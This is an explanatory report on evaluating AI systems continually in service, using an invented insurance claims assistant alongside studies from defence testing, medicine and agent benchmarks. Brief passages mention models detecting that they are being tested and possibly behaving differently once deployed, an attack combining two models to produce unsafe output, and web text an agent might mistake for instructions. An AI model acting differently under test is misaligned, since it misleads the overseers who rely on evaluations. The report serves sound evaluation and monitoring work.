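# Testing and evaluating AI systems as part of their everyday operation

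## Testing as a stage and testing as part of operations

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. For example, a pilot flies a new aircraft at a set speed and altitude while instruments log the vibration in its wings, and an engineer then compares the logged figures with the limit in the contract. Both steps inform a release decision, in which a responsible authority allows the system to do real work and sets the conditions.

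In much of engineering, testers finish their work and an authority approves the system before it enters service. Everyone concerned then assumes that the result holds for as long as the system stays in use. This is called separate-stage testing. In embedded evaluation, an organisation instead evaluates a deployed system continually as part of its everyday operation, using the cases it actually handles. Interest in embedded evaluation has grown with AI, because developers change AI models often and the models meet cases that no tester foresaw.

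### The staged model in the US Air Force

The US Air Force founded its Test Center in 1951 to standardise its testing and reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. The Department of the Air Force (DAF) later requested a study from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. One chapter of that study, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes the testing sequence that developed at the center.

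The office that manages the purchase starts by writing a T&E master plan. The plan contains the thresholds the system must reach, the higher objectives the buyer hopes it will meet, the criteria for judging results, and the points at which someone must decide whether the programme continues.

Developmental testing comes next. Engineers check components, then subsystems, then hardware and software together, and establish whether the product meets the contract. For aircraft, the main concern at this stage is flight safety. Operational testing follows. Testers give the system to the kind of people who will use it, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, to find out whether those people can accomplish a mission with it. A radar might meet every specification and still fail operational testing because a tired crew cannot read the display.

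For aircraft, the two phases do not overlap. A system that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. Once a system passes both, the Air Force clears it for use in the field. The Air Force declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit without test personnel can use the system effectively. Full operational capability often comes several years later, when the unit can use and maintain the system across all its intended missions. According to the National Academies, this second milestone "represents completion of a system's T&E and development efforts".

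Some testing continues after that point. The Air Force runs follow-on tests, and when something breaks in service, the crews expect the test community to find the fault and fix it. But this work is done in response to an upgrade or a failure, and nobody keeps measuring whether the system still performs as it did in the test.

Testing as a stage has worked well for hardware. The National Academies committee notes that aircrews trust new equipment because of the record testers have built over 70 years. But *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023), written by two senior Pentagon testing officials, describes the usual contractor, developmental and operational tests as a series of separate, expensive events that yield limited information. Realistic missions are tested last, so serious problems tend to surface just before fielding, when the programme has no time or money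 left to deal with them. Programmes then often cut capabilities to stay on schedule.

For AI, the committee found a more basic fault at the handover from testing to operations. It considered a hypothetical AI capability under favorable conditions, in which the data are in place, the requirements are reasonable, and the testers have the computing equipment to retrain the model when it falls short. The capability passes, the test community certifies it, and an operational unit receives it "to employ and maintain". The process then fails because the unit has no equipment for monitoring the model, no requirement to monitor it, no means of retraining or re-certifying it, and nobody trained to do this work.

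The committee also doubted that the two phases can stay separate. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the same study, lists the lack of a clear line between developmental and operational testing first among the ways AI differs from earlier systems. For example, when engineers retrain a model on last month's data from the field, they are doing development with material from operations. The committee therefore wanted T&E to continue throughout an AI system's life.

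### The counterpart at AI companies

Companies that develop large AI models also treat testing as a stage. They run a set of evaluations before releasing a model and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on a pair of models that Anthropic released in September 2026, treats a card of more than 200 pages as usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on the model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI, and on the safeguards against misuse.

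Outsiders also contribute to system cards. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, supplied a summary for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR dated its observations 23 September and said they concerned an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, 47 days later. By then METR had published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers there for its wider view. This example shows that a system card holds findings about a particular version, at a particular time, under the evaluators' conditions.

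Developers revise such findings. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. But such a revision concerns the model in general. A hospital or an insurer that builds the model into a service still has to find out how it performs on its own patients or claims, and commonly does so with one more test before release.

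### A loop inside daily work

The example from here on is an invented insurer whose AI assistant triages 20,000 claims a week. The assistant reads each claim as it arrives and marks it for quick payment, ordinary handling, urgent help or investigation. Before release, the insurer tested the assistant on 500 cases for which experienced claims handlers had agreed the right answer. The assistant made 10 ordinary errors (2%) and no serious ones. An ordinary error causes some delay or takes some of a handler's time, and someone later corrects it. A serious error does harm that is hard to undo, such as leaving a family whose house has burnt down waiting for weeks in the ordinary queue.

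A manager approved the assistant based on that result. In its first week of service, the assistant received 40 times as many claims as in the test. If the 2% rate carried over exactly, it would make about 400 ordinary errors a week. When testing is a separate stage, the insurer cannot tell whether the true number is 400 or 1,200, because no one has systematically checked any cases beyond the 500 in the test.

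Embedded evaluation closes that gap with a loop of five steps.

1. Record. The insurer stores an operational record of each claim: what came in, which version of the assistant handled it, what the assistant did and produced, what the human handler did next and, where known, how the claim turned out.
2. Sample. Nobody can check 20,000 claims a week, so the insurer draws some of the records for checking, in a way that lets them stand for the rest.
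3. Grade. A grader, who may be an experienced handler or another AI model, judges whether each sampled output was acceptable. The criteria are the ones that applied to the 500 test cases.
4. Compare. The insurer sets the result against a baseline, meaning the measured behaviour that later behaviour has to match. At the start this is the test result of 2% ordinary errors and no serious ones.
5. Act. Someone with the authority to do so leaves the assistant as it is, restricts it, has it repaired, returns to an earlier version or orders a new test.

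Suppose the insurer grades 200 claims in a week. Four ordinary errors would match the 2% baseline. Twelve would mean a rate of 6%, and chance in the sampling is a poor explanation for an increase that large. The graders find that nine of the twelve came from a new claim form that a partner company introduced in the spring. The manager sends claims on that form to human handlers until the developers have corrected the assistant. The corrected version then starts to build up its own records, and the nine claims join the test set for the next release, so the process is a loop in which the last step feeds into the first. An insurer that stored every record but graded none would not be evaluating the assistant, though the records might be useful after a lawsuit.

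Embedded evaluation is easy to confuse with monitoring uptime, which nearly every company with a website already does. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort the monitoring of AI into six kinds. Operational monitoring covers whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service, while functionality monitoring covers whether the system continues to work as intended. The claims assistant could run for months without an outage, answer every claim within two seconds, and still send every family forced out of their home by fire to the wrong queue. Its uptime figures would be perfect, because they don't measure whether the output was right, which embedded evaluation has to judge.

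The other is "shifting left", a software engineering phrase for moving quality checks earlier in development, which is further left on a project timeline. The insurer would be shifting left if its developers ran the assistant on sample claims every evening while they were still building it, instead of waiting for the examination on 500 cases. They would catch faults sooner and more cheaply, but they would not learn how the assistant handles a claim form that did not exist yet. Early testing and testing in service meet different needs, so an organisation can do both, as the Pentagon's recent guidance asks.

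### How the idea developed

Software engineers made testing part of operations before AI developers did. DevOps, short for "development and operations", joins the people who write a program with the people who keep it running, and gives them automated tests and monitoring for each change. Rao and colleagues say it emerged as a common approach in about 2008. MLOps later applied the method to machine learning, where engineers also have to monitor and retrain the model. Rao and colleagues caution that these tools supply only a small part of the measurement that more advanced AI needs. One difficulty is that a misrouted claim, unlike a program crash, goes unnoticed until somebody reads the claim.

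In defence, the argument gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, held that the testing used for traditional systems could not give enough assurance about AI and that "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary. It recommended continuous testing across the Department of Defense and called for built-in instruments that would let agencies monitor AI systems' performance while they run.

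Two years later, Collins and Senechal named the military version "T&E as a continuum". It would inform decisions from the earliest analysis of a mission through to operations and sustainment, the long period in which a unit uses and maintains a system. Much of their proposal is about shifting left, with testers joining the designers early and working from shared digital models. It overlaps with embedded evaluation in the operations and sustainment period, where they had in mind systems that keep learning in the field. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment's *developmental Test & Evaluation as a Continuum* has since defined developmental testing as also occurring "throughout operations and sustainment".

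The National Academies committee went furthest the same year, calling for "real-time operational testing". Under this approach, the Air Force would have to keep maintaining and testing AI systems once they were operational, which the committee described as a fundamental departure from past practice. It also asked for equipment to record what fielded systems do and for a senior official to take charge of the work. Its model was commercial practice, above all in self-driving cars, where companies continually monitor, retrain and redeploy their systems. The evidence for that model is weaker than the committee's confident recommendation suggests. The committee relied on briefings from companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA and contractors that develop testing tools, and it conceded that even in industry the field was still under development. It did not compare failure rates under the two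 approaches.

The committee still wanted a testing stage before release. For systems that can kill, or on which safety or a mission depends, it agreed with the Pentagon's operational testers that every substantive update should pass a short operational test before it reaches the field. It expected these tests to get shorter in most cases with successive versions. On this view, embedded evaluation supplements testing before release and makes later tests shorter.

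Parts of this are now Department of Defense policy. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testing of AI "must extend into operations and sustainment". Programme managers must document in advance which conditions will trigger new testing after fielding, and testers must help detect changes in the incoming data promptly. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. But the manual excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text and would power a claims assistant, and the guidebook leaves most guidance on testing it to future editions.

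In practice, however, the Pentagon is weakening testing before deployment without yet having made testing part of operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, consider "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models, which do many tasks and keep changing. They report that the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of the newest models within 30 days of their release, and that it created a board that can waive any testing requirement not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, itself facing cuts, took all its public reports off its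 website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. Two members of Congress have written to the defence secretary to demand an explanation.

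## Why a test result stops describing the system in use

The manager who approved the claims assistant inferred that because it passed on 500 test cases, it would work on the 20,000 claims that arrive each week. This prediction follows from the test result only if several other things are true. The test cases have to resemble the claims that customers send. The assistant in service has to be the one that was tested, and it has to stay unchanged. The sample has to be large enough for rare failures to appear. Customers and claims handlers have to behave as the test's designers assumed. And the assistant has to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

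Engineers have always relied on premises like these. They can usually take them for granted with steel bolts, because the bolts in a batch are alike, change slowly and, unlike AI systems, do not behave differently depending on how a customer words a request. With AI systems, any of the premises can fail, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### What established test methods assume

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, looked for such premises in published military practice. The paper covers AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use software tools, keep a memory and may hand parts of the work to other agents. Armed forces are buying agents for command and control, which means directing forces during an operation.

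Richard and colleagues argue that confidence in a fielded system requires a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what must hold for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument explains why observations under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field. At the insurer, the claim is that the assistant sorts insurance claims acceptably and the evidence is the result on 500 cases, but nobody has written down the argument. Richard and colleagues think the problem with agents lies in the argument, because a programme can carry out every test the rules require and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

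To identify the argument's usual assumptions, the researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from defence ministries, testing agencies and advisory bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. The practices covered eight dimensions, including robustness, security and teamwork between people and machines. They also covered three stages: testing single components, testing the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment. In July and August 2026, the researchers also held a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people who work in operational testing, defence purchasing, the evaluation of advanced AI, and military AI policy.

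They then asked what each method assumes about the thing being tested, and kept an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions in four clusters, and they concluded that the properties of agents weaken all eight.

| Cluster | What the methods assume | What weakens it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the relevant behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent composes new actions in pursuit of its goal |
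| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult as it works |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed before deployment | New tools and further agents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up |
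| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed throughout the test | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | The tested behaviour of the parts is a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no tester has seen |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in in time | The agent acts quickly, opaquely and in large volume |

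Richard and colleagues ran no field trials. They inferred how well each assumption holds for agents from descriptions of methods and the properties of agents, and most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agents. They chose interviewees from their own contacts. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and public documents contain little about the informal craft of people who run test ranges. The study is therefore good evidence of what published methods assume, but it cannot show how often an assumption fails in service or how much damage follows. That evidence has to come from systems in use and from experiments with real people.

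### Test cases and real cases

Testers cannot try every input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each group. This works if the inputs in a group are alike in the ways that matter. Richard and colleagues give an example of a group whose members differ in an important way. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas, and also to reassign the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester who samples one from the group may see only the harmless one.

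The insurer's 500 cases have the same weakness. They came from past claims, and none of them includes the form that a partner company introduced in the spring. An agent makes the problem harder because it collects part of its input while it runs. If the assistant could search the web for repair prices, its testers could list the sites it may visit but could not know what those sites would contain on a given day. A page might even contain text that the assistant mistakes for an instruction, which a check of the page's format would not reveal.

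A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in outside studies than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65.

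Results varied widely around the average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. One widely cited validation, summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found an AUROC of 0.63. In that validation, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

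Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest three likely reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model did not generalise well between hospitals, its developers had judged it against non-clinical outcome labels, and it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors tend to order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a high score could follow the doctor's suspicion when it was supposed to come first.

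Some results shrink less. Epic's model of unplanned readmissions scored 0.70 across five studies in the same meta-analysis, against the company's 0.73. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in live use, against Epic's internal figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site.

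The headline figure held up, but a hospital could not have used it to plan work on its wards. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more patients. At the 60% setting, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to meet the criteria for sepsis. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each correct one.

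The published figures also leave out some patients whom a hospital has to treat. On the developer's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Change without a new version number

Developers normally handle change by freezing the system, numbering each version, and retesting after any declared modification. This is enough when the system's behaviour depends only on its software, but an agent's behaviour also depends on what it has stored since it entered service.

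In one scenario from Richard and colleagues' study, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of ships and aircraft. It combines reports from radar, aircraft and submarines' acoustic sensors, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next. The agent also carries over its own inferences from earlier observations without marking them as inferences, and they influence its later conclusions. After some weeks, the officer coming on watch relies on an agent whose behaviour depends on material that did not exist during the test. The software is the same, so no rule requires a new test, and the configuration records show no change. Wiping the memory would restore the tested state, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy bought the agent to provide.

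The same thing could happen at the insurer if the claims assistant kept notes. Suppose that in March it records that a repair firm inflated an invoice. It consults the note whenever the firm's name appears and adds another suspicion each time. By June it sends every claim that mentions the firm to investigation, although its version number has not changed. If the insurer reran the 500 test cases on a fresh copy, the result would still be 2%, because the fresh copy would have no notes.

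A test result can also stop describing a system once that system is connected to others. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models. Each model complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but together they produced unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack, the figure does not carry over to ordinary teams of agents, but the experiment does show that models that test as safe separately can be unsafe together.

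Even a frozen model with no memory and no partners can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A test that asks each question once records only one of the possible answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured what such a test misses. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of small variations on one task. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

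On the ordinary measure, the chance that a single answer is correct, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences in single-answer accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and 29.4 points on consistency.

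Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers in a family have to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong, and if those errors had been spread at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes answered correctly. An organisation can find and fix the first kind of fault after a single run, but the second kind may not show up until the system is in use, because the model can pass a case in the test and fail the identical case a week later.

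The variations within a family matter as much for the claims assistant. In most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing one version of a task was therefore weak evidence that a model would pass similar versions. But the scores are not error rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images.

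Variation from run to run also makes comparisons harder. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the systems' variation between runs. A tester who ran each design only once could easily pick the worse one.

### What 500 clean cases can show

The claims assistant made no serious errors in its test. That is reassuring, but a short calculation shows by how much.

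Suppose that the assistant makes a serious error on a share *p* of claims, and that errors are independent. The chance that it handles *n* claims in a row without a serious error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 500 clean cases in a row would be less than one in a hundred. If the true rate were 0.1%, the assistant would have about a 61% chance of a perfect record on the insurer's test, even though it would make 20 serious errors a week in use, each harming a family.

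The conventional 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 cases it gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 120 serious errors on 20,000 claims a week. The insurer should not expect that many, and the true number may well be zero, but the test cannot rule out any number up to about 120 a week at the usual 95% confidence level.

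The same rule gives the number of test cases needed to support a given limit on errors. To show that the assistant makes no more than ten serious errors a week, or 0.05% of claims, the insurer would need 6,000 test cases with no serious errors. To show that it makes no more than one a week, the insurer would need 60,000, which is as many claims as it handles in three weeks. If experienced handlers took ten minutes to agree on the right answer to each case, preparing the larger test would take 10,000 hours.

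These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and a fair sample of future cases. Five hundred claims from the same storm contain less information than five hundred unrelated ones. If the test set contains no claims on the new form, a clean result sets no bound for that form.

Failure rates are harder to bound when each test case needs a person. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the summary of a session at an international meeting in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out that testers of AI usually rely on very large numbers of runs. Tests that involve operators can get "at best" tens of participants for most systems. If 30 operators each complete one mission without a serious failure, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 10%.

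### People who do not behave as the test assumed

Most tests of language models give the model a complete, clearly written problem and score its answer. In everyday use, people have to describe the problem themselves and decide what to do with the answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person who falls ill at home, and four others listed the medical conditions relevant to each. Participants had to name a relevant condition and choose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search.

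When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people without a model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without a model.

The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. Wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage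 in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual substitutes for real users did little to predict this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

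The study ran in the autumn of 2024, and much better models have appeared since. Its participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would close the gap, but an experiment with a later model suggests that it narrows without disappearing. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by another language model. They replaced that model with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and kept the agent, GPT-5.2, unchanged. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, and its highest success rate with one of them was 77.8%.

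The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and went along with the agent's mistakes. Of the real customers' messages, 29% were very short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote when playing the customer. A real customer is more likely to write "I need help with a return" and wait to be asked for the order number. When models trained to imitate people played the customer, the agent's success rates were lower than with real customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role.

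The study also raises doubts about how the benchmark measures success. The benchmark counts a conversation as a success if the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known errors in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement. The participants were also acting out a written role, so someone who had really missed a flight might behave differently from them.

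Employees who work with an AI system can also change its results. Helmer and colleagues observe that many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check whether people do. Testers also often forget that a person may overrule a machine that was right. Helmer and colleagues give no measurements, but in their professional judgement, a system that is 95% reliable but whose mistakes are hard for an operator to correct may do worse in practice than one that is 90% reliable and works better with its operator. At the insurer, the 2% error rate therefore describes the assistant alone. The rate that customers experience also depends on whether a handler with a full queue notices that a claim is in the wrong place.

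### Behaviour under test

The last premise is that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real work. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

The claims assistant might be able to recognise a test because the policy numbers are all invented, the letters contain no spelling mistakes, and no claim has a blurred photograph attached. This makes the result misleading only if the model also acts on these signs, for instance by taking more care than it would with an ordinary claim. In that case, a larger test measures the wrong behaviour more precisely, because every added case has the same signs. Of the five premises, this is the hardest to check from inside a test, because checking it requires a comparison with records of what the model does when there are no signs of a test.

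### Would better tests before release be enough?

Someone who defends testing as a separate stage could accept all of this and reply that the insurer simply ran a poor test. It used 500 old cases, ran each of them once and involved no customers. The insurer would then need a larger, more realistic and more frequent test, but would not need to change its daily operations.

A larger test solves the sample-size problem. If the assistant handles 6,000 cases without a serious error, the upper bound falls from 120 serious errors a week to ten, and running each case several times would expose the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found. But adding more of last year's claims mainly makes the estimate more precise for last year's claims. The test still doesn't cover the new form or the notes that the assistant has made since March.

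More realistic tests fix more of the problem. Bean and colleagues want developers to test medical assistants with a diverse range of real users before release, and their study shows that such a test can find failures that exams and simulations miss. Zhou and colleagues propose a cheaper mix of simulated and human testing. Developers would use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The second Epic model also supports the objection. Each health system tuned it on its own past patients, and its ability to rank patients by risk then held up in use.

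Realistic tests are hard to build, though. Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated customer to act more like the people they had observed. Some features of its behaviour became more human-like, but on 50 tasks its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The gap between its success rates and those of real people also widened. Realistic cases would also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but the insurer could not tell from the test alone whether it had removed them all.

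Testing more often partly solves the problem that the system changes after a test. Frequent tests detect the effects of a new version and, if the insurer refreshes the cases each time, changes in the claims. They still miss whatever happens between tests. If the agent has memory, they also miss the effects of what it has stored, unless the testers copy the memory of the agent in service along with its software.

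An insurer that followed all of this advice would test the current assistant, with all its notes, every week or so on newly arrived claims in the customers' own words. It could get those claims and notes only from its daily operations. It would then be doing most of what embedded evaluation involves, but it still wouldn't know what the handlers did with the answers or how the claims turned out. Richard and colleagues reach a similar position on military agents, arguing that some of the evidence can come only from service, so the decision to field a system becomes "a continuing act".

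A serious error in a test before release harms nobody, an advantage that operational data cannot replace. Embedded evaluation also needs many cases to show that serious errors are rare. At 200 graded claims a week, the insurer would need 300 weeks, or nearly six years, without a serious error to bring the upper bound on serious errors down to one a week. The assistant would not stay the same for that long.

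## Recording what the system does at work

Once the claims assistant is in service, the insurer can evaluate it only from stored records. If the insurer didn't keep the photographs that came with a claim, a grader can't later judge whether the assistant put that claim in the right queue. The insurer also has to decide what to store before it knows which questions will come up.

### One claim, field by field

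Suppose a woman reports a kitchen fire on a Tuesday in June. She sends a short message, two photographs and an estimate from a repair firm. The assistant looks up her policy and the firm, then marks the claim for investigation. On Thursday a handler opens it, reads that the family is sleeping in a car, and moves it to urgent help. Three months later the insurer pays in full. A complete operational record of this claim has eight fields.

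| Field | What the insurer stores | Question it cannot answer without the field |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message, photographs and estimate as they arrived | Was the decision right, given what the customer sent? |
| Retrieved documents | The policy and the entry on the repair firm, as they stood that Tuesday | Did the assistant misread a correct document or follow a wrong one? |
| Model and prompt version | The model, its settings and its standing instructions | Did errors increase after a particular change? |
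| Memory state | The assistant's notes when it opened the claim | Would a fresh copy have decided differently? |
| Tool calls | Each lookup or action, with what went out and what came back | Did the assistant check the right customer and the right firm? |
| Output | "Investigation", with the explanation that the handler saw | How often is the assistant wrong? |
| Operator's response | The handler's move to urgent help, with the time and reason | How many errors do handlers catch, and how many correct decisions do they overturn? |
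| Later outcome | Payment in full, with no sign of fraud | Did the graders' idea of the right answer hold up? |

The version field has to record more than the model's name. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it was doing something. On 16 April it added an instruction for the model to write less.

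Each change affected different sessions on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. All three changes were to the software and settings around the model, so an analyst who grouped sessions by model name alone would have mixed affected sessions with unaffected ones.

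The recorded settings must also match those the model received. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed logs that listed the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, as zero for Anthropic's models. But the software had left the setting out of its requests, so the models ran at the provider's default.

The claim for an ordinary kitchen fire went to investigation because the estimate came from the firm in the assistant's March note about an inflated invoice. A grader who cannot see that note in the assistant's memory cannot explain the decision. Copying the whole memory into every record may take too much space, but the insurer can store each change with its time and reconstruct the notes for any claim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends recording such changes in a form that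 resists tampering.

Tool calls matter because an agent can reach the same answer in different ways. Khatchadourian compared repeated runs on 50 invented data problems at a financial firm, where the agent had to repair, escalate or quarantine each faulty record. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, it chose quarantine every time, but the log of only one run contained a call to the tool that alerts a human, a difference an evaluator would have missed by storing only the decisions.

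Recording only the tool names is still not enough, because a lookup of the wrong customer has the same name as a lookup of the right one. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats permissions as a separate item to record. Without that record, the insurer might know that the assistant cancelled a payment but not whether it had the authority to do so.

A handler's acceptance of a decision doesn't prove the decision was right, because the handler may have read the whole claim or may have just clicked a button to clear the queue. It helps to store how long the claim was open and which documents the handler viewed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also recommends logging what the grader saw, the criteria and the verdict. With these records, the insurer can tell a bad decision by the assistant from a bad grade.

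The outcome is the hardest field to fill. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that, after deployment, true answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The insurer's assistant also influences which outcomes anyone learns. If it marks a fraudulent claim for quick payment, nobody investigates, and the record shows a satisfied customer instead of a fraud.

### Where each input came from

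The provenance of a piece of information is where it came from and what people or programs have done to it. A widely used standard, W3C PROV, describes provenance with three classes, which *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends to AI agents. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or software responsible. The assistant's note about the repair firm is an entity. The assistant was the agent responsible for the activity that produced it, the handling of a claim in March. That activity used another entity, the firm's invoice.

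These links let the insurer trace an error in both directions. Suppose the March invoice contained a typing mistake and the firm had done nothing wrong. An analyst can follow the links from the kitchen fire back to the invoice, then forward to every other claim that the note influenced. The links also separate what the assistant observed from what it inferred, a distinction that the naval agent in Richard and colleagues' scenario lost.

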